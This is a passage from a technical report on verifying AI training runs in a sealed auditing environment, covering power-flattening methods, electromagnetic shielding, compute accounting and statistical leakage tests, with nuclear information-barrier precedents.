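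Their software, Firefly, runs matrix multiplications on a GPU whenever the training job leaves it underused. It can raise power to the chip's rated maximum and slows training by less than 5 percent. But it has to read activity counters every millisecond, which occupies many processor cores. The counters don't separate one program's activity from another's, so Firefly must pause regularly to check whether the real job has resumed. A fast meter could record those pauses as small dips in power. A fault in the dummy work can also crash the training job, because the two share the GPU. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar program, which draws up to 800 watts, on a training cluster spanning a whole region.

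Nvidia's GB200, a newer chip than the H100, has a built-in power floor. The operator sets a minimum draw, limits on how fast power may rise and fall, and a *stop delay*, which is how long the chip stays at the floor after work stops. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90 percent of rated power on a recorded training trace, which raised energy use by 10.5 percent. They could not set the floor any higher, and brief peaks still reach at least 110 percent, so the draw can still vary by at least 20 percent of rated power. The feature also wears out with use, and the chip keeps a lifetime counter for it.

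To hide when a verification job finished, the power floor would have to last until the deadline, no matter when the work stops. A fixed stop delay would not be enough, because if the chip always holds its power for two minutes after the work stops, an observer can subtract two minutes to find when the job ended.

### Why batteries do not hide the total

Batteries and capacitors can flatten power draw without wasting energy, by charging when the chips need little power and discharging when they need a lot. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU. In the company's own test, these power supplies cut peak demand on the grid by 30 percent while a language model was training.

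For the example job, 65 joules per chip would cover short dips. If power falls by 165 watts per chip during communication, the capacitors can make up the difference for 0.4 seconds, which is longer than the roughly quarter of a second needed to average the gradients. They could not cover a communication phase that fills 30 percent of a 24-second step, because that would require about 830 joules per chip.

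Hiding when the job ends requires a battery. To spread the example's 225 kilowatt-hours evenly over 64 minutes, the environment would need about 64 kilowatt-hours of storage. Even then, the observer could multiply the flat 211 kilowatts by 64 minutes, subtract the overhead and estimate NB from the remainder. Storage changes when the energy is drawn but hardly changes the total. That is an advantage for a data centre, but a prover who needs to hide the total can do so only by burning extra energy.

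Batteries also don't hide the chips' heat. The chips warm the cooling water when they work, so an observer who can measure the water's flow and temperature can still see roughly when the work ended. Dummy arithmetic flattens the heat as well as the power draw.

### Following an artificial trace

Holding power perfectly constant is difficult, because a controller has to notice a change before it can correct it. Each change in the program therefore leaves a short blip on an otherwise flat line. Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, in *Maya*, steer the power along an artificial, constantly changing curve instead. Every 20 milliseconds, their controller compares the measured power with a target and adjusts the clock speed, the share of forced idle time and a "balloon" program that burns power on demand. The target at time T is

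$$a + b \sin(2\pi T / c) + \text{noise}$$

and the software picks new random values for a, b, c and the noise after every 6 to 120 readings. The changes in the target look like a program's activity, so an attacker can't filter them out in the way that it could filter out simple noise.

The researchers trained classifiers on traces recorded with each defence running:

| What the attacker tries to identify | Random settings | Constant target | Artificial trace | Guessing |
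|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (11 options) | 94% | 62% | 14% | 9% |
| Video being encoded (4 options) | 72% | 90% | 24% | 25% |
| Web page, from the wall socket (7 options) | 51% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

The constant target did worse than random settings in the video test because the remaining peaks stood out against the flat background. With the artificial trace, one program finished after about 121 seconds with no visible change in the power readings. A padded job needs to hide the end of its real work in the same way. Programs took 47 percent longer on average but drew 29 percent less power, so total energy hardly changed.

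These tests used ordinary processors with at most 40 logical cores, and attackers who sampled no faster than every 2 milliseconds. Scaling the method to 512 GPUs that wait for each other at every step would be a substantial project. The method would also require a longer time budget, because although the example job would take 59 minutes and still fit into the 64-minute budget, the largest model in its class would need about 94 minutes. The controller changes the clock speed in response to power, which depends on the data, so the job would no longer run in constant time and the prover would depend entirely on the fixed deadline to hide the variation.

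### Smooth enough for the grid

A power trace can meet a utility's requirements and still reveal the rhythm of training steps to a spy. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a grid requirement that limits swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second. The example job repeats every 24 seconds, or about 0.04 times per second, so a system could meet that requirement without changing the rhythm of the steps. Choukse and colleagues also consider a utility that tolerates swings of 10 megawatts. The whole example job draws a third of a megawatt, so it could switch fully on and off without exceeding that limit.

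NVIDIA designed its storage to smooth the load on the grid but lets power fluctuate freely inside the rack, so a meter between the power supply and the chips would still record every step. Data centres can install batteries for a whole site to smooth slower and larger swings, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls the control design for high-performance smoothing an open challenge.

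| Method | Slowdown | Extra energy | What a meter can still pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy arithmetic (Firefly) | Under 5% | As much as the gaps require | Brief dips when the software pauses |
| Power floor (GB200) | Little | 10.5% in simulation | Swings of up to 20% of rated power or more |
| Capacitors (GB300) | None expected | Only conversion losses | Total energy and slow changes |
| Artificial trace (Maya) | 47% longer on processors | Almost none | Little at millisecond scale, untested on GPUs |

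Dummy arithmetic combined with capacitors looks like the most practical choice for the example environment, since H100s don't have the built-in power floor. The arithmetic hides the total energy and the end of the job, and the capacitors absorb dips too short for software to react to.

### Filters and metal enclosures

A filter on the supply line removes fast signals, but it has to let the mains current through. According to MIRI, filters sold for shielding secret government equipment typically pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. The training steps repeat thousands of times more slowly than that, so their rhythm would pass through the filter. Even the optimiser update, which takes between 1.6 and 26 milliseconds in the example, would largely get through.

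MIRI's design adds a device that injects noise into each cable, which MIRI expects to reduce the capacity for hidden messages to tens of bits per second. Even at ten bits per second, a 40-minute job could leak 24,000 bits, and seven are enough to reveal a parameter count. The noise would also hide nothing from the verifier, which generates it and can subtract it from the readings. This subtraction is how the verifier's own sensors are meant to keep working while the device runs. The prover has to generate the noise if it is supposed to protect the prover's secrets.

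In the rest of the design, sheet metal surrounds eight server racks. Cables, air and water pass through conduits with at least two right angles, vibration isolators separate the racks from the floor, and the cooling water falls through open air inside a tank so that it can't carry sound or electrical signals. Radio antennas outside would pick up very little. Slowly changing magnetic fields are harder to block. MIRI cites measurements in which fields below 200 cycles per second passed through a centimetre of copper almost unchanged, and an experiment that sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. An observer that close might pick up the rhythm of the training steps, so the design also has to rely on guards and distance.

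MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The estimate is rough. It comes from a three-week desk study, and MIRI marks it as work in progress and had difficulty determining the price of mass-produced power filters. Eight racks of the type MIRI considers hold 576 GPUs, about as many as one of the three clusters in the example, so the parts for enclosing all three would cost $105,000 to $450,000. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices would destroy or disassemble hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

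### How dummy work undermines accounting

Flattening the power draw can interfere with verification. Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, which checks a data centre's power draw against its declared jobs. A gap suggests that someone ran undeclared work. Dummy work that flattens the draw also uses energy that no declared job accounts for, and a dishonest prover can replace some of that work with a secret training run.

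The possible damage depends on how much of the data centre's power draw the prover flattens. Adding 10 percent of dummy arithmetic to the whole training run in the example would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a second model of the same size on a trillion tokens.

The lowest bound that Kimpson and colleagues reached on undeclared computation is 5.9 percent of a chip's capacity, and about 70 percent of that bound comes from uncertainty about overhead power. Dummy work that the verifier can't check has the same effect as more uncertain overhead. Adding 50 watts of it per chip to their formula roughly doubles the bound, to 12 percent. If a trusted sensor measured the overhead directly, the bound would instead fall to 3 percent.

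The prover has a reason to resist such precise measurements. A verifier that can account for computation to within a few percent could also estimate the example model's size to within about 7 percent from a single unpadded job.

### Ways to have both

The least intrusive arrangement is to flatten power only inside the auditing environment. The ordinary data centre then runs no dummy work, so accounting there works as before. The verifier can no longer use power to account for compute inside the environment, where the dummy work for 300 jobs comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. This loss is limited because a secret training run is useful only if somebody can get the finished weights out, and the environment releases little more than a verdict. The prover loses more, because the original training run remains unflattened and a meter on the data centre can still record its steps and total energy.

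The cheapest way to reduce that leak is coarse reporting, in which either the prover or the meter rounds energy use up to a large unit. The unit has to be large compared with the total over the whole reporting period, because small roundings average out. Without padding, the 300 jobs in the example use about 61 megawatt-hours. If the verifier receives that total to the nearest megawatt-hour, it knows the average energy per job to within 1 percent. A unit of 100 megawatt-hours hides the figure well, but could also hide up to 2.9 × 10²³ undeclared operations per report, about 5 percent of the training run. The training run uses some 2.5 gigawatt-hours, so hiding its size would require units of gigawatt-hours, which would make the accounting nearly worthless to the verifier.

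Another approach is to make the dummy work reproducible, so that the verifier can check it like any other declared work. The software generates its matrices from an agreed random seed and records hashes of the products. To test whether C = AB for matrices with n rows and columns, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 6n² operations, compared with 2n³ to recompute the product, or about 2,700 times fewer when n is 8,192. If the matrices contain whole numbers, the comparison is exact.

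Making the dummy work reproducible leaves the prover's power draw somewhat less smooth and takes some computing time. Firefly responds to the chip's activity from one millisecond to the next, so the software would have to log how much dummy work it ran in each gap, or follow a fixed timetable that fits the gaps less closely. The log must also stay secret, because anyone who knows how much dummy work filled a fixed energy budget can subtract it to find how much real work was done. The verifier must therefore check the log inside the sealed environment.

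The environment could also read the power meter. The readings would enter over a one-way link, software would compare them with the declared work and the dummy work, and the verifier would learn only whether they are consistent. Kimpson and colleagues' test suits this arrangement because it checks only whether the measured energy exceeds the most that honest work could explain. The parties have to fix that threshold in advance, because a verifier that could vary it would find the exact energy use within a few queries.

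For rival states, this is probably the best of the four arrangements, since it allows precise accounting without giving the verifier precise readings. However, the verifier can't search the power trace for anomalies that nobody anticipated, and it has to trust that the meter is genuine and that the software applies the agreed test. The prover must let the sealed environment process records of everything its data centre does, which makes that environment a more valuable target. The arrangement also protects the prover only from the verifier. In a rented data centre, the operator can attach its own meter, so the prover still needs the dummy work to protect itself from the operator.

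## Testing whether a protected job still leaks

Before the prover brings a real model into the auditing environment, the parties can test the protections on models that contain no secrets. They run two models that differ in one number, such as the parameter count, and check whether an observer could tell the runs apart. Cryptographers test encryption hardware in much the same way.

### Stand-in models

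A *stand-in model* has the structure of a real model but no commercial value, so both parties can know everything about it. For the running example's budget class, one pair of stand-ins could have 80 and 160 billion parameters, the smallest and largest sizes in the class, but the same batch size, number of steps and software. Another pair could differ only in batch size. For jobs that scan a whole dataset, the parties would vary only the dataset's length.

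The stand-ins should also include a few sizes in between, because the software may choose different kernels for different layer widths, and a leak may affect only some kernels. Training the stand-ins briefly on public text makes them more realistic, since models with random weights might draw a different amount of power than trained models do. Testers should falsify records in some runs and deliberately crash others, to check that the verdict still arrives at the deadline.

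During each run, the testers record everything an observer could measure, including the verdict's arrival time, the memory in use, the size and timing of packets, and the power draw. They record at the best resolution the observer could have. If an observer could get close to the chips, the testers also need antennas to record electromagnetic emissions. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights of convolutional networks from the emissions of Nvidia GPUs.

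The testers should run the two models in random order. If all the small ones ran on Monday and all the large ones on Tuesday, a warmer machine room on Tuesday could look like a leak. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), which tested new digital signature schemes, warns that a biased set-up produces such false reports. The testers can check for bias by putting the same model in both groups, which should show no difference. They can also add a one-second delay to one group's verdicts to confirm that the test can detect a leak.

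### The two-group test

The standard comparison is Welch's t-test. For groups A and B, with average measurements x̄, standard deviations s and numbers of runs n, it calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

The t statistic is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical difference that chance alone would produce. Testers of cryptographic hardware usually take a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of a leak. If the groups are the same, chance produces such a value about once in 147,000 tests.

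Goodwill and colleagues introduced this approach as Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), and the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 builds on it. Reparaz and colleagues' software tool, dudect, applies the t-test to running times. *FreeSBee* (2026), which describes a compiler for constant-time code, uses dudect's method to test a decryption program, comparing runs that decrypt the same input every time with runs that decrypt random inputs. The test recalculates t after every measurement to show whether it is growing, since a real leak tends to make t grow with the square root of the number of runs.

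For verification jobs, the parties would use one stand-in model as the fixed input and other stand-ins from the same class as the random inputs. A medium-sized model might take about as long as the average of the others even if size affects the timing, so the parties should repeat the test with several fixed models. *FreeSBee* also repeats the test, because some fixed inputs reveal a leak sooner than others.

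### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the padding leaves a difference of δ seconds between the two models, and random variation has a standard deviation of σ seconds. With n runs in each group, the expected t reaches 4.5 when

$$n = 2\left(\frac{4.5\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With 4,050 runs per group, the testers have only an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 seconds under 1 second of noise, because t falls below its expected value half the time. About 6,700 runs per group would raise the chance to 90 percent.

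Cryptographers can easily collect this many measurements. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* used 210,000 by default. But 8,100 verification jobs of 64 minutes each would occupy the example's 512 chips for 360 days.

The parties can reduce the chip time needed for testing in several ways. They can look only for differences of at least 1 second, which requires 41 runs per group and takes three and a half days. Halving the noise cuts the number of runs by three quarters. Jobs with a few training steps and a one-minute budget would allow 8,100 runs in under six days, but they would miss effects that build up slowly, such as heating, so the parties would also need some full-length runs. They can also separately test the gateway that releases the verdicts, without using any AI chips.

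*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that estimates from a small first sample how many runs are needed. Testers can also set a threshold below which a leak is too small to matter. The researchers tried the test on KyberSlash, a known leak of about 20 clock cycles in encryption software. It reported the leak when the threshold was one clock cycle but not when it was 100 nanoseconds.

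### Why a pass proves little

*Rosita++* (2021), which describes a tool for removing leaks from cryptographic code, points out that passing the t-test means only that it found no leak for the chosen inputs and number of recordings. Other inputs or more recordings could still reveal one.

The t-test also compares only averages. Suppose verdicts for small models arrive within a tenth of a second of the deadline, while verdicts for large models are often a second early or late. If the averages are equal, the t-test detects no difference, but an observer who sees a verdict arrive a second late can infer the model is probably large. Dunsche and colleagues note that dudect misses differences of this kind. Their test compares quantiles, such as the times by which 10, 50 and 90 percent of the verdicts have arrived.

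*A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) recommends adding the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. If 90 percent of the small models' verdicts have arrived by a certain time but only 60 percent of the large models' have, the statistic is at least 0.3.

Tests can also report leaks that don't exist. The t-test assumes that runs are independent, but heat left in the chips by one run can affect the next. Dunsche and colleagues found that existing tests report too many leaks when successive measurements are correlated. An earlier tool, RTLF, had reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that researchers could not find in the code, and correlated measurements probably caused the error. *SILENT* accounts for the correlation by estimating how long it lasts and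 resampling the data in blocks of that length.

Testing many measurements at once also produces false alarms. A power meter that takes 1,000 readings per second records 3.84 million in 64 minutes. If the testers compared the groups at each reading, they would expect about 26 values of t above 4.5 by chance. Raising the threshold to about 5.7 would keep the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent, but would make real leaks harder to detect.

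### Combining all the measurements

Suppose running time, memory, traffic and power each let an observer pick the right one of two models 69 percent of the time. If the four measurements have independent, normally distributed noise, an observer who combines them is right 84 percent of the time. After the two-group tests, the parties should therefore also run a classifier that uses all the recordings together.

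The testers train the classifier on some of the stand-ins, then test whether it can identify the size of the others. They must hold back whole models, and preferably whole days of recordings, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by recognising a particular model or a day's temperature. With 400 held-back runs, half from small models and half from large ones, guessing would usually score between 45 and 55 percent, so a higher score suggests a leak.

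A regression that estimates the parameter count directly can detect a gradual relationship between the measurements and the parameter count. Someone who knows only the budget class can guess 113 billion and be wrong by at most a factor of 1.41. If the regression's estimates for unseen models are consistently closer than that guess, the padded job still leaks information about the parameter count.

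Cankaya mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li that comes close to this test. They gave readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to a version of the language model Claude, which classified jobs by model size and by whether they were training or inference. The parties could also give their recordings to outside researchers, because a better classifier might find a leak that the first one missed.

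### An acceptance rule

The parties can use these results to set a rule that limits how many classes of model an observer can distinguish by watching one job, and how many jobs the verifier may order on one model. With ten budget classes, the first limit would be ten classes, or 3.3 bits, per job. The tests then have to show that an observer can't distinguish models within the same class.

The second limit is necessary because an observer can average noise away, just as with random delays. Let D be the difference in average timing between two models in the same class. An observer who knows both averages from the stand-ins, and has timed n jobs on one of the two models, can identify it with a probability of at most

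$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a difference of 0.1 seconds under 1 second of noise, this gives:

| Jobs timed | Chance of identifying the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 300 | 81% |
| 1,600 | 98% |

If the parties accept a chance of 69 percent, they can allow (σ/D)² jobs, which is 100 here. They don't know the true D, so they should use the largest value consistent with the test. *SILENT* reports a leak only when it finds strong evidence that the leak exceeds the threshold. A test with few runs is therefore easy to pass, but a prover about to expose real secrets needs evidence that the leak is small.

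If a test with N runs per group measures a difference of zero, D is at most 1.96σ√(2/N) with 95 percent confidence, and the cap is N/7.7 jobs, whatever the noise. To allow 300 separately timed jobs, the parties would need about 2,300 runs per group, or 205 days of full-length jobs. Releasing one combined verdict for all 300 jobs requires much less testing, but it doesn't help against a cluster operator, who can still measure every job.

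The cap has to include retries. It should also cover fine-tuned versions of the same model, since they have the same parameter count and let the observer keep averaging.

### Faults and their signs

Some leaks come from rare faults, which averages can hide. If one verdict in 1,000 is ten minutes late, and only for large models, a t-test with 1,000 runs per group gives a t of about 1. The testers should therefore check the logs for unusual runs before they calculate anything.

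| Visible sign | Probable fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict arrives early | Some code path bypasses the timer, often after an error | Hold all messages, including error reports, at the gateway |
| Retries cluster on large models | Large jobs strain the memory, network or time budget | Raise the budget for the whole class |
| Memory errors near the budget limit | Fragmentation or temporary buffers | Leave more spare memory and test at the top of the class |
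| Later runs are slower than earlier ones | Chips reduce their clock speed as they heat up | Lock the clock lower and warm the chips up first |
| Durations change suddenly on one date | A software update replaced some kernels | Return to the tested version or repeat the tests |

An early verdict should fail the test immediately. Other faults may appear only after many runs. The sampling formula for false records applies here too, so testers need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 percent of jobs.

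These runs also help the parties interpret later failures. Cankaya argues that the parties need to use testing to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them, and to agree in advance on how to investigate other alarms. Otherwise a cheating prover could pass off violations as malfunctions, or the verifier could treat every malfunction as a violation.

### What nuclear inspectors did

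Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because a radiation measurement that confirms an object is a warhead can also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed *information barriers*, which protect the classified data while displaying meaningful unclassified results (MacArthur, 2000). Cankaya cites two of them, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for the auditing environment.

*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes TRIS, a system built by Sandia National Laboratories. TRIS measures an object's gamma rays, sorts them into 17 energy groups and compares the result with a stored template. The object passes if the reduced chi-square, a measure of the mismatch, is below 4. One processor handles the classified data and another communicates with the operator. Once a measurement begins, only numbered message codes pass between them.

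Both designs fix the measurement time. Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, wrote that the measurement cycle "should be of a fixed duration" so that an observer learns nothing about the raw data. A device that stopped after counting a set number of gamma rays would finish sooner with a stronger source. TRIS stops collecting data after a fixed time, but Seager and colleagues don't mention a fixed time for the analysis that follows. Sastre also suggested that CIVET could repeat a measurement if it detected too little radiation. Unless the fixed cycle includes time for a repeat, the extra time would leak information in the same way as a retried verification job.

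Sastre wanted both countries to negotiate and test the software, and each to examine the equipment in its own laboratory. The inspected country would examine it before the measurement, and the inspecting country afterwards. He chose this order because a leak does immediate and permanent harm, while discovering cheating a few days late probably does the inspector little harm.

A team of Russian experts later studied CIVET with its developers at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) considers each component from the viewpoint of someone guarding the secrets and of someone trying to steal them or falsify the result. It recommends checking the system before and during measurements with unclassified samples, ideally some above and some below the threshold for passing. For AI training,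 stand-in models with honest and falsified records would serve the same purpose.

### Who should run the tests

The prover should test first, on an identical copy of the environment in its own laboratory, because it has the most to lose from a leak and a dishonest verifier would have a strong incentive to hide any leak it found. The verifier should then run stand-in jobs with falsified records to confirm that the environment can still detect cheating with the protections in place. A third party could choose the order of the runs and keep it secret until both sides have submitted their results.

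Joint tests give the verifier reference measurements, which it could use to calibrate its estimates of the prover's real models. Cankaya notes that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica, so the prover can't prevent this calibration by refusing to test.

The verifier can't take the machines home after the real jobs, because AI servers have disks and other permanent storage that might still hold the prover's secrets. Sastre proposed doing this for CIVET, but his design had no memory that kept data without power. For computer chips, Vanier and colleagues describe an alternative in which the parties buy many identical chips and choose at random which to install and which to take apart. The parties could do the same with whole servers, but it would be expensive.

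The parties should repeat the tests after every change to the software, chips or budgets. This is a heavier burden than it was for nuclear inspectors. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) presents only the third version of TRIS since 2001, while AI software can change several times a year. They would probably have to freeze the software for each round of inspections and test its replacement between rounds.
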